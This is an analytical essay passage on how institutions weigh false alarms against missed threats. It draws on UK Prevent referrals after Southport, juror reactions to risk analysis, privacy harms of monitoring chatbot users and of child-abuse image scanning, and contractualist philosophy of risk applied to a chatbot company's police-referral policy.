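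Rudakubana never reached that stage. Garden Court North Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 1 report finds “catastrophic” failures by multiple agencies* notes that officials dismissed the concerns partly because he expressed no clear ideology. An official review later found that they had closed his case too early and had enough evidence to take it further. Sir Adrian Fulford, the chair of the public inquiry, was harsher in April 2026. He found that no organisation had taken ownership of the risk, and that Rudakubana's parents and the authorities could have prevented the murders by acting earlier (Jacques, 2026, *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk*).

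Fulford knew the outcome, and hindsight can make scattered warnings look like a pattern. But the inquiry also had other evidence, including three referrals and a long record of violent behaviour. The review's finding is especially important because it implies that staff misapplied the existing threshold. If so, the remedy would be to assess people with similar records better rather than to report many more people.

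Schools, police and other services did report many more people. *Referrals to anti-terror programme soar by 27%* (Knowles, 2025) gives figures for the year to March 2025 and for the part of that year after the attack, so readers can work out the figures for the months before it. *Extreme right-wing ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme* (Rennolds, 2026) gives the latest annual total, which the government published in August 2026.

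| Period | Referrals | Same period a year earlier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April to 28 July 2024, before the attack | 2,428 | 2,200 | 10% |
| 29 July 2024 to 31 March 2025 | 6,350 | 4,722 | 34% |
| Year to September 2025 | 10,293 | 7,408 | 39% |

Referrals were already rising, but much more slowly. According to Counter Terror Business' *Prevent referrals at record levels*, the Home Office, which runs Prevent, said the trend could not be directly attributed to the attack. It is right that the link is unproven, since online extremism and other events could have contributed, but the attack and its publicity are the most obvious explanation for such a sudden acceleration.

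It is harder to tell how many of the extra referrals were false alarms. Bro Radio's *Record number of referrals to counter-terror programme as cases surge* reports that the share of referrals Channel took on rose from one in ten to 18 per cent. ASIS International's *Prevent program referrals* puts the number taken on at 1,810, which would be about 1,070 more than the year before. Referrals rose by 2,885, so Channel took on more than one extra person for every three extra referrals.

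This is weaker evidence that the old threshold was too high than it first appears, because the panels were under the same pressure as the teachers and police officers who sent them cases. If everyone becomes more cautious, both referrals and the share accepted can rise without any change in how dangerous people are. Prevent had also changed how it assessed cases. Jarvis (2025), a ministerial statement to Parliament, mentions a new assessment framework in September 2024 and new guidance on thresholds a year later.

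The type of case that officials had overlooked is still hard to sort. In the year to September 2025, 56 per cent of referrals involved no identified ideology, and Channel took on only 7 per cent of those. Another 818 referrals concerned a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks. Almost none of these people will do what Rudakubana did. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025) examined his case and that of the man who murdered the MP Sir David Amess. It recommended that Prevent keep accepting people fascinated by extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks while trying to improve the quality of referrals.

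In this case, agencies neglected a type of threat more than a group of people, since the public does not ignore children at a dance class. A violent teenager without an ideology did not fit the counter-terrorism programme, and each of the other agencies could regard him as someone else's responsibility. The scandal exposed this gap, but the evidence does not show that closing it required the whole increase in referrals.

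The official guidance *Key principles of Prevent* (2026) says that unnecessary referrals are "far better" than missing someone who needs support. It does not say how many unnecessary referrals one miss is worth, so it would justify almost any threshold. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found that panels were discussing more borderline cases, which increased the risk of inconsistent decisions between areas. It recommended that the Home Office agree on a single view of thresholds.

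The auditors found evidence that Channel helps the people it supports, but said it is inherently difficult to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism. Complaints receive less attention than cases that Prevent missed. The government promised the Independent Prevent Commissioner that it would report by the end of 2026, more than two years after the attack, on whether the complaints system needs statutory powers (Home Office, *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques*, 2026).

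### Why institutions avoid writing a threshold down

An institution could resist the loop by recording in advance how many false alarms it will accept to avoid a miss. After a death, it could then show that it had expected some misses and explain why. But a jury may read the record as proof that the institution knew people would die and decided to let them.

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. A judge later reduced the sum to about $1.1 billion. Viscusi attributes the jury's award partly to an analysis in which the company compared the risk of burn injuries with the cost of changing the design.

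Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors punish such analysis in general by giving almost 500 people eligible for jury service descriptions of car accidents. In some versions, the company had weighed the costs and benefits of a safety measure beforehand, and in others it had done no analysis. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done an analysis, and even a sound analysis did not protect it.

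Companies that put a higher value on life were punished with larger awards, even when they used the kind of figure government agencies use. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, meaning that jurors start from a number they have seen, such as a company's value of several million dollars per life, and adjust it too little.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun was not surprised that jurors punish companies for weighing the costs and benefits of safety measures, given the public outrage over Ford's use of a similar analysis to reject an $11 safety change to its Pinto car. Jurors may also have a reasonable motive, since punitive damages are partly for people who knowingly disregard a danger, and a written analysis is evidence of what the company knew. They may also object to a company saving its own money by risking its customers' lives.

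That objection applies less to a threshold for reporting people. Lowering such a threshold mainly burdens harmless people, so a company that accepts some misses may be protecting others as well as itself. Nobody seems to have tested whether jurors see the difference. Presentation probably matters, since *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) found that awards varied with how the economic analysis was presented at trial. It also found that mock jurors would not or could not follow instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards, so a judge's explanation might not help much.

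These experiments used imaginary companies, so they cannot show how often real institutions avoid analysis for fear of juries. But a manager who expects a lawsuit after the next miss has a clear incentive to describe the threshold in general terms, keep the cost ratio out of emails and leave the rest to staff judgment. Vague wording also makes the threshold easier to move, because staff can start acting on weaker evidence without anyone approving a new rule.

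The law could make a written threshold less risky for an institution, for instance by protecting it if it had estimated both kinds of error, published its reasoning and followed its own rule. California's immunity for therapists shows that legislatures can offer such legal certainty, but it protects only therapists who give a warning. Protection for a well-reasoned threshold would also have to cover some decisions not to act.

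## What monitoring and mistaken reports cost the people watched

To weigh false alarms against missed threats, an institution has to know how much harm its false alarms do. It should also count the harm that monitoring does to people who never set off an alarm, because the decision rule for referrals leaves that harm out. When a chatbot company looks for dangerous users, its software scans everyone's conversations, its employees read a small share of them, and the company reports a few users to police.

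Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, sort the injuries from misuse of personal information into seven kinds: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Autonomy harms include losing control of one's data and chilling effects, where people avoid lawful speech or reading because someone may be watching. The table matches these categories to the three layers of cost, using the invented company with 100 million users as the example.

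| Layer | People affected | Typical harm | Main categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 100 million | Saying less, feeling watched | Autonomy, psychological |
| Human review | About 100,000 | A stranger reads a confidence, or the company closes an account | Relationship, autonomy, economic |
| Report to police | About 1,000 | A police visit, a search, detention, a lost job | Physical, economic, reputational, psychological |

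Discrimination can occur in any layer. Citron and Solove point out that surveillance already falls more heavily on poor people and people of colour. A system that looks for threats would also burden people who write about violence for harmless reasons, such as crime novelists, people with intrusive thoughts and victims describing what someone did to them.

Only the harm from scanning is diffuse, meaning small for each person and spread over very many people. A harmless man whom police detain because of a report suffers a large harm, and he is as much an identified person as the victim of an attack.

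### Reading and searching after the 2013 disclosures

The best measurements of how scanning affects the people watched come from studies of government surveillance. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), including details of an internet surveillance programme called PRISM. The surveillance was already under way, but the public learned much more about it that month, so researchers could look for a sudden change in behaviour.

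Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered terrorism-related topics taken from a Department of Homeland Security keyword list. Average monthly views fell 19 per cent, from about 2.78 million before the NSA surveillance disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards. Penney then fitted a model that separates an immediate drop from a change in the longer trend, and ran it on other groups of articles for comparison.

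| Articles | Immediate drop in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, leaving out "Hamas" | 24% | Yes |
| 30 on terrorism that raters thought most sensitive | 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies | 19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

The drop of about a quarter overstates the effect, because traffic to the whole site fell by 15 per cent in the same month. Subtracting that leaves about 10 percentage points. The gap between the most sensitive articles and those on security agencies is only 7 points, but it widens to about 18 when Penney corrects for the correlation between one month's traffic and the next.

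News also affects what people look up. Penney left out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had multiplied its readership. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures and made the later fall in readership look larger than it was.

Some scholars had expected any chilling effect to fade as people got used to being watched. Penney found no sign of this in the 14 months after the disclosures. Views of the 47 articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month and then began falling by about 26,000 a month. But a trend that long could have many causes, so it is weaker evidence than the sudden drop.

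Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google Trends data from 11 countries on 282 search terms, which independent raters had scored for sensitivity. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker reports that US searches for terms likely to interest the government fell by about 5 per cent. In the other ten countries, people on average also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder".

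That last result matters most for a chatbot company, because someone who avoids looking up eating disorders may go without help, while someone who avoids looking up anthrax probably loses little. It is also the least secure result. StatsChat (2014), a statistics blog, described the paper that spring as finding a change in the United States but not in other countries. It also noted that other categories of search had fallen by a similar amount, which makes it harder to attribute the drop to fear of the government in particular.

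Both studies measured total traffic, so they cannot show who stopped or what those people did instead. Tucker suggests that users abroad may have switched to search engines outside the United States. Switching harms the user less than giving up the search, but it might make no difference to a company trying to prevent attacks, which loses the evidence either way.

### What people tell chatbots

People may confide in a chatbot more readily than in a search engine. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?*, an October 2026 study, found that almost all participants shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and some described grief and trauma. Most took no steps to protect their privacy. A few avoided voice conversations because they thought they would more easily get carried away and reveal too much when speaking.

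This suggests that the chilling effect on current users is small, or at least that they also have a strong desire to confide. But the study only covered people who confide in chatbots, so it missed those who have stopped, and it asked about privacy in general. Nobody seems to have measured how many people with violent or suicidal thoughts keep quiet because they expect a company to read what they write or call the police.

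Even a small deterrent effect could matter. Suppose one in 1,000 of the invented company's users, or 100,000 people, would tell the chatbot about such thoughts if they weren't monitored. If monitoring deterred 5 per cent of them, the same proportion as the fall in US searches, 5,000 people would say nothing. If losing that conversation were a fifth as bad for them as a false alarm, the total harm would equal that of 1,000 false alarms, as many as the company causes by referring everyone its reviewers keep. If it were a hundredth as bad, the total would equal that of only 50. Saying nothing might even protect some of these people, if the chatbot's answers would have made them worse.

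The harm from scanning depends on what users believe, which may have little to do with where the company sets its threshold. A company that already scans everything could double its referrals without silencing anyone, provided nobody heard about it, but one widely reported arrest of a harmless user might silence thousands. The harm from scanning therefore matters mainly for deciding whether to monitor at all and what to tell users, while the harms from review and reporting matter directly for setting the thresholds for those steps.

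Scanning can also harm users without silencing them, because they could go on writing exactly as before and still feel less secure. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) adapted Citron and Solove's classification after participants described harms it did not cover, including a loss of psychological safety.

### When a stranger reads the conversation

Human review protects users from some false alarms, because an employee can recognise a short story that software has mistaken for a plan. But it also means a stranger reads the story, or a confession the user has never made to anyone else. In the invented example, reviewers clear almost all of the harmless people whose conversations they read, and most of those people will never find out that anyone read them.

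Citron and Solove would still count this as a harm. They divide relationship harms into an immediate loss of confidentiality and later damage to trust, which can bring back the chilling effect. After the dating app Grindr shared its users' HIV status with analytics firms, some users said they would no longer reveal their status on any dating app.

American courts have been reluctant to find that people are injured when a company keeps their information but nobody uses it. Citron and Solove describe two cases in which cable companies kept customers' personal data that the law required them to delete. Federal appeals courts refused to let the customers sue, because merely keeping the data had not injured them. On that reasoning, a company that keeps a user's flagged conversation does not injure the user unless somebody uses it.

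The courts' view has some merit, because a reviewer who spends two minutes on a conversation, dismisses it and forgets it does much less damage than one who closes the account. But the company may keep the file, and a dismissed flag can look like a warning sign in hindsight.

### A father's photographs

The harm from mistaken reports is easiest to see where companies scan private files for images of child sexual abuse, which they have done for much longer than they have reported threats made to chatbots. In 2022 the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill described what happened to a father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark.

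In February 2021 Mark's young son had painful swelling of the genitals. A nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video consultation, and a doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribe antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the photographs to his Google account. Two days later Google disabled the account. He lost his email, his contacts, his photographs of his son's early years and his phone number, which was also with Google. Without the number and email address, he could not receive security codes for some other accounts.

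Mark appealed and explained about the infection, but Google refused to restore the account. It had also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Google still refused to restore the account after the police had cleared Mark.

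The software correctly detected a child's genitals in the photographs. The photographs were innocent because of why they were taken, but the images did not show that reason. A threatening message to a chatbot poses the same problem when the conversation does not include its innocent explanation.

Much of the harm to Mark also came after the mistaken report and was avoidable. Google could have asked for the doctor's records, let him keep using his email during the investigation, or reopened his account afterward. Each step would have reduced F, the harm a false alarm does. A lower F justifies acting on weaker evidence, so a company that wants to report more people has a particular reason to build a good appeals process first.

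### How many reports are not criminal

Mark's case does not show how common such mistakes are. US companies must report apparent child abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports about people abroad to police in their countries. Some of those police forces have counted how many reports involved a crime.

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from the centre in 2024 and judged that about 48 per cent were not criminally relevant under German law. Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Police confirmed 20 per cent as child abuse material and found that 11 per cent were clearly something else. The council also found that police kept data about people they had cleared. Critics of scanning often quote a Swiss federal police figure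 that about 80 per cent of reports were not criminal.

These percentages are not comparable error rates, because a report can fail to be criminal when the software made a mistake, when the person in the picture was an adult, or when the law differs between countries. Not every such report leads to an investigation. If an officer opens a file, sees a family on a beach and closes it, the main harm is that another stranger has seen the photograph. The German figure therefore includes many people whose files were reviewed but who were never investigated.

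Even so, scanning for images should be easier than looking for future attackers, because an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, while a violent message is at most evidence that somebody might commit one. Germany had slightly less than one non-criminal report for each criminal one, compared with 167 harmless users for each attacker at the invented chatbot company.

### Europe's rules on scanning messages

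The European Union has argued for years about which of these harms to accept. Its privacy rules for electronic communications normally bar messaging services from scanning private messages, but a temporary exemption let companies do so voluntarily to find child abuse material. CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that the exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. In July, the Council adopted a new exemption that runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

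Negotiators are still working on permanent rules. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), they have provisionally left encrypted messages out of these too, and have scheduled their next talks for 8 December 2026. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), from the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Parliament's negotiators want to allow searches only of particular users, with a judge's approval, and only for images the authorities already know about. The Commission and the Council disagree.

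Parliament's position would reduce the burden on the people watched at every layer. Most users would no longer have their messages scanned, and a judge would consider the evidence before a search began. Limiting searches to known images would also spare people like Mark, whose photographs were new. But a new image is more likely than a known one to show a child who is still being abused, so this limit would also mean missing cases where a report could do the most good.

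Supporters of scanning stress those misses. *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, a statement by the EPP Group, the largest in the European Parliament, says that up to 99 per cent of reports have come from companies' voluntary searches. It also says that the lapse in the rules meant "as many as 55,000 reports of child abuse missed every single day". The 99 per cent figure is a good reason to think that ending voluntary scanning would leave many real cases unreported.

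The second figure is hard to believe for Europe alone. It would amount to about 20 million reports a year, whereas Germany, the EU's most populous country, received roughly 200,000 in 2024, or about 560 a day. The figure probably includes reports from the whole world. Using it also means counting every lost report as a missed case of abuse, although German police found that nearly half of the reports they received involved no crime.

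### Why these costs are hard to price

If a company prices the loss of privacy by asking users what they would pay to avoid it, the answer depends heavily on how the company asks. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein offered shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that let researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. About half of the people who first received the anonymous card kept it when offered a swap for the $12 card. Of those who first received the $12 card, only about one in ten gave up $2 to become anonymous.

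The two groups faced the same choice, so neither answer is obviously the true value of their privacy. A company should ask users how much they would accept to give up private conversations if they are entitled to them, or how much they would pay to avoid monitoring if it is part of the service. The second question will produce a much lower figure. By choosing a question, the company takes a position on whether users are entitled to privacy, which is part of the moral disagreement.

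Observing what people do instead of asking them does not reliably show how much they value privacy. Most chatbot users take few precautions, but this may be because they care little about privacy, do not know who can read their conversations, or cannot imagine what could happen as a result. Citron and Solove argue that a market cannot put a fair price on privacy when people's expectations about their data are wrong.

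Chilling effects are harder still to observe, because a company has no record of the messages its users decide against sending. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early account of chilling effects, conceded in 1978 that the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Studies like Penney's have since detected some of this silence by comparing behaviour before and after a sudden change in what people knew. A company that has monitored its users from the beginning has no unmonitored period to use for comparison.

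Lawsuits do not put a price on lost privacy either. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that people could not sue over army surveillance if their only complaint was that it made them afraid to speak. Few people would sue over a harm worth a few cents anyway. Citron and Solove observe that if everyone sues together, even tiny payments to each person could bankrupt the company, which makes judges reluctant to recognise the harm. A company may therefore face an enormous claim after one miss but no claim for the privacy that all its users have lost.

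### Users who accept monitoring

Many people would say they are happy to be monitored if it prevents attacks. In a Pew Research Center and Washington Post poll in June 2013, days after the first Snowden stories, 56 per cent of Americans found it acceptable for the NSA to track telephone records to investigate terrorism, and 41 per cent did not. Only 45 per cent favoured monitoring everyone's email and other online activity to prevent attacks, while 52 per cent were against it. Chatbot monitoring is closer to the second proposal, since it involves what people write rather than whom they call.

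If half of users would accept monitoring for the sake of safety, a company should not count every scanned conversation as a harm. Some users might even benefit from knowing that someone could step in. A person frightened by their own thoughts, for example, may want the company to notice.

But a majority in favour is weak evidence about the people most likely to fall silent. Pew found in a later survey that about a third of Americans who had heard of the government's surveillance programmes had taken at least one step to hide or shield their information. People with violent thoughts who want help give up much more by agreeing to monitoring than people with nothing sensitive to say, who lose little and will probably never be the subject of a false alarm. There may be too few people with violent thoughts who want help to affect a survey's result.

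Respondents also rarely learn how many mistaken reports they are agreeing to. A more useful survey would describe all three layers, give a realistic ratio of harmless to dangerous people among those reported, and tell respondents about someone like Mark as well as about the victim of an attack. It could also ask people who have had violent or suicidal thoughts whether they would still have told a chatbot about those thoughts.

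## Whether to weigh people's risks beforehand or their harms afterwards

A chatbot user might accept a tiny chance of being mistakenly referred to the police in exchange for a slightly lower risk of dying in an attack, and then object strongly when officers arrive. Both reactions can be reasonable, and philosophers disagree about which should decide whether a policy is fair.

Much of the debate takes place within contractualism, a moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed. On this theory, an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a rule only because of what it does to them personally, and philosophers call such an objection a complaint. The best rule is the one against which the strongest complaint is as weak as possible. People can't combine their complaints to make a stronger one, which protects individuals from having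 to bear terrible burdens so that many others can gain small benefits.

Comparing complaints is simple when everyone knows what will happen. But most policies only create risks, so contractualists have to decide whether a complaint is weaker when the harm is unlikely.

### Two ways to measure a complaint

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses an example by the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill one million children unless they receive a vaccine, and there is time to produce only one of these three:

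- **Vaccine 1** saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- **Vaccine 2** gives every child a 99.9 per cent chance of full protection and a 0.1 per cent chance of none. About 1,000 children will die, but nobody can know which.
- **Vaccine 3** fully protects 999,000 children and is certain to fail for the other 1,000, whom doctors have already identified by their genes.

Ex ante contractualists multiply each harm by its probability beforehand. A 0.1 per cent chance of death gives a child a weaker complaint than a certainty of a paralysed leg, so they prefer Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1. They reject Vaccine 3 because 1,000 known children could complain of certain death. Ex post contractualists count in full any harm that somebody will foreseeably suffer. Some children will almost certainly die with Vaccine 2, and death is worse than a paralysed leg, so they choose Vaccine 1 over both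 others.

Frick defends the ex ante view by imagining a choice for one child, Ann. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 2 then has an expected value of 9.99, and anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true of every other child. If Ann died, the person who chose could truthfully tell her parents that it was the best choice for her on the available evidence.

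The ex post view seems to forbid too much. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of air travel, which will sooner or later injure someone on the ground with falling debris. A severe injury is worse than going without flights, so on a strict ex post view air travel is wrong.

The ex ante view seems to permit too much. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes a rule that lets doctors choose a few people at random for painful and dangerous experiments. If the research saved enough lives, the rule would be in everyone's interest until the doctors made their choice. Frick replies with what he calls a decomposition test, which requires each step of a procedure to be justifiable to everyone at the time someone carries it out. Forcing an unwilling person into an experiment fails this test, even if the rule looked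 good beforehand. A referral policy also has a later step, at which the company harms someone it has already picked out.

### Arguments for rescuing the trapped miner

In Frick's version of the mining example, one miner is trapped and will die unless rescued. The money for the rescue could instead cut each of 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent, which would save two lives on average.

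Frick compares the miners one pair at a time. Almost everyone would save one person from certain death rather than reduce another person's risk of death from 3 to 1 per cent. Each of the 100 miners has only that weaker claim, and contractualists do not add claims together, so the trapped miner should be rescued. Rüger points out that the safety measure has only about a 60 per cent chance of saving at least two miners, so it is unclear whether an ex post contractualist must prefer it on the grounds that two deaths are worse than one.

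Frick's difficulty is that the comparison stays the same however many other miners there are. With a million of them, the safety measure would save 20,000 lives, and the trapped miner would still have the strongest claim. Frick accepts that the number of deaths must override that claim at some point. Rüger objects that a theory is not worth much if its defenders can set it aside whenever it gives the wrong answer. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, is more sympathetic and concludes that ex ante contractualism identifies important considerations even if it cannot supply a whole ethics of risk. That seems right, but an institution setting a threshold also needs a way to decide how much weight to give those considerations, and Frick's argument doesn't provide one.

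Norman Daniels defends the same priority because he thinks concentrated risk is worse than spread-out risk, though he accepts that reasonable people disagree. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, illustrates Daniels's argument with five women in danger. If nobody acts, Alice and one of the other four will die, but nobody knows which one. A rescuer can save either Alice or the unknown woman. Daniels sees a reason to save Alice because she faces certain death, while each of the others has a 75 per cent chance of living.

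Żuradzki replies that sharing chances fairly can also count against an identified person. Suppose five men will all die unless someone acts, and a rescuer can save either Anthony or one of the other four, without knowing which of the four it will be. Choosing the four gives each of them a 25 per cent chance of survival, so it spreads the chances more widely but leaves Anthony to die.

Stefánsson argues that a given increase in someone's chance of survival matters more when it starts low, much as a first pair of shoes is worth more than a fourth. So raising the trapped miner's chance from almost zero to near certainty is worth more than giving 100 fairly safe miners one extra percentage point each. The same principle explains why it seems right to toss a coin when two patients need one kidney. It would also favour the four men over Anthony, but Stefánsson can accept that, because the principle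 gives priority to people at high risk and all five men start with no chance.

This argument is less useful for referrals. Stefánsson applies it to survival and perhaps to similarly grave harms such as paralysis, and a police visit is usually much less serious. He also allows that an extra chance of survival may become more valuable again when someone is almost certain to survive, as nearly everyone a referral policy protects is.

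Caspar Hare rejects the idea that chances are goods to share out. As Żuradzki reports, Hare thinks that someone who dies is not much better off for having had a good chance of living. But he still defends some priority for identified people, because there may be no fact about whom a preventive measure saved. If a city vaccinates everyone, for example, there may be no fact about which residents would otherwise have died. Hare argues that, other things being equal, it is better to do something very good for one person than something moderately good for each of several, and better to spread harms than to concentrate them.

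A prevented attack fits this description, because who died would have depended on who happened to be in the shopping centre that day. It is still hard to see why this makes preventing it less important, since somebody would have died, even if there is no fact about who.

### Arguments against relying on identification

Rüger's main objection to Frick is a case in which a villain locks 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at 25 boxes made of thicker glass. The thicker glass would stop the bullets but shatter, permanently disfiguring the 25 hostages inside. If the bystander can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the box made of ordinary glass, contractualists agree that he should protect her.

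Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. If full health is worth 10, disfigurement 9.5 and death 0, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then favours shooting at the weak box, so one person would die to spare 25 others a much smaller harm, only because the bystander cannot see who that person is.

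Żuradzki makes a related objection about medical tests. Suppose a test could show which children a vaccine cannot protect. On Frick's view, those children's complaints count in full if the test is simple and free, but count for less if it is extremely expensive. The right choice could therefore change when the price of the test falls, although nothing about the children has changed. What counts as identifying someone is also unclear, and Żuradzki sees no moral reason to favour a person because a public official happens to know their surname or ID number.

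Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve propose deciding as one would with full information. A fully informed bystander would protect the person in the weak box, whoever it was, so a bystander who does not know who is in it should do the same. By the same reasoning, Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccine 2. Frick could answer that this overrules the reasonable wishes of every child's parents. The disagreement is about whether a choice can be unfair when everyone affected has good reason to want it beforehand.

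*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses and extends a series of cases that Michael Otsuka uses to test these views. In them, a government can stop a comet from spreading a deadly disease only by putting someone else in danger. Under one option, a Florida man, Bob Johnson, will lose a leg. Under the other, each of 40 million Californians faces a 1 in 40 million chance of death. The cases differ in how the Californians' risk arises.

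| Case | What happens in California | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | Dust kills the one person with a certain genetic condition | 100% |
| Wheel | A random wheel selects one person to die | 100% |
| Guns | A separate gun points at each person, and each fires at random | 63% |
| Gas (added by Steuwer) | A gas will probably do nothing but might kill everyone | 1 in 40 million |

In every case, one Californian dies on average. Otsuka would sacrifice Bob Johnson's leg in the first two, because somebody is certain to die otherwise. It would be odd to treat Guns very differently from Wheel, since in Guns the chance that several people die balances the chance that nobody does. But ex post contractualists cannot explain why the government should choose Florida in Gas unless they add complaints together, because even the worst-off Californian has only a 1 in 40 million chance of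 dying.

Mass attacks combine features of Guns and Gas. A policy that prevents three deaths a year on average might do so by preventing one attack a decade that would have killed 30 people. An ex post contractualist who discounts for uncertainty would find a weaker complaint in any one year than if three separate killings were almost certain.

Steuwer thinks Dust differs from the other cases. The Californian with the genetic condition already exists and will certainly die if the government chooses that option, so that person has a full complaint even if nobody can discover their name. In the other cases, each person's fate still depends on chance. This version of the ex ante view avoids the problems raised by Rüger's opaque boxes and Żuradzki's expensive test, because it depends on the danger a person is actually in rather than on what the decision-maker knows. It still gives less weight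 to people whose deaths depend on future chance.

### Two attempts at a compromise

Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but lets people complain about the risks they faced as well as the harms they suffered. If a man plays Russian roulette with someone else's life and the gun does not fire, the other person can still complain about the risk. A child given Vaccine 1 can complain about a paralysed leg and about having faced certain paralysis. A child who dies after receiving Vaccine 2 can complain about death, but about having faced only a very small risk of it. If risks count enough, the first child's total complaint is stronger and Vaccine 2 is the better choice.

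Suikkanen treats the miners similarly. The trapped miner can complain both of death and of being unable to rely on other people's help, and together these outweigh the complaints of the two miners who would die later. But if there were a million other miners, a rule that always favoured rescue would expose everyone to so much risk that the safety measure should be chosen instead.

These are sensible answers, but Suikkanen doesn't say how much a risk should count. He points out that some version of the theory will match whatever answers seem plausible in such cases. That protects the theory from counterexamples, but a company could not use it to find a threshold without first deciding how to weigh the risks.

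Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, offers a narrower reason to favour identified people. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver at a man, with a one in six chance that it goes off, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is the same. But if the box is empty, firing at the man to spare the box would endanger him for nobody's sake, which nobody could justify to him. Zameska therefore recommends destroying the box. The man's standpoint is definite, meaning that a real person certainly holds it, while the standpoint of the possible person in the box is indefinite.

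On this account, knowing who someone is matters only as evidence that someone exists to whom an action must be justifiable. Zameska limits the conclusion to equal harms and leaves the question of unequal harms open, but suggests that an indefinite complaint might be discounted by the chance that anyone holds it. Even with equal harms, the view seems to favour destroying a box that may contain 100 people. Zameska accepts this but attributes it to the fact that contractualism in general does not add complaints together.

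The distinction is hard to apply to an attack. The people who visit the shopping centre certainly exist and only their fate is uncertain, so they are like the man facing the revolver. But "the person this user will kill" may not exist, which seems more like the case of the box. The answer should not depend on which description a company uses.

### A referral policy at two moments

Suppose that a chatbot company with 100 million users mistakenly refers 1,000 of them a year, and that its referrals prevent three deaths a year in a public of 100 million. These figures are invented. When the company adopts the policy, each user faces a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a mistaken referral, and each member of the public's yearly risk of being killed falls by about 1 in 33 million.

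If the users and the public are the same people, the policy is in everyone's interest when a death is more than about 333 times as bad as a mistaken referral. The policy would then be acceptable on Frick's view. Adding up the expected harms gives the same answer, because the policy causes 333 mistaken referrals for each death it prevents. This fits Fried's (2012) argument in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles amount to aggregation under another name. Fried thinks the others would rule out all action if applied to ordinary conduct that risks harming others.

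The two methods give different results when some users face more risk than others. Suppose all 1,000 mistaken referrals fall on 100,000 users who often write about violence, such as crime novelists and people with intrusive thoughts. Each of them has a 1 in 100 chance of a mistaken referral, so the policy is in their interest only if a death is at least about 333,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral. Adding up the harms gives the same total as before, but on Frick's view these users now have a much stronger complaint.

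When the company decides a particular case, it knows which user the police will almost certainly visit if it makes the referral. A typical referral has about a 0.3 per cent chance of preventing a death, which lowers each person's risk by only 3 in 100 billion when spread over 100 million people. The user clearly has the strongest ex ante complaint, so on Frick's view the company should not refer them. Under his decomposition test, the company also cannot reply that the user had reason to accept the policy beforehand, so it could justify adopting the policy but not carrying it out.

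None of these philosophers discusses referrals, so the table applies their principles to the example. "Ratio" means how many times worse a death is than a mistaken referral.

| View | When the company adopts the policy | When it decides about one typical user |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up expected harms | Adopt if the ratio is above 333 | Refer if the ratio is above 333 |
| Frick | Adopt if the ratio is above 333 and everyone faces the same risks | Do not refer, unless the number of deaths at stake overrides the user's complaint |
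| Steuwer | As Frick, but with a full complaint for anyone whose fate is already settled | Do not refer, unless a particular person is already in serious danger |
| Scanlon's original ex post view | Adopt, because a death is worse than a mistaken referral | Follow the policy, because the theory judges general rules |
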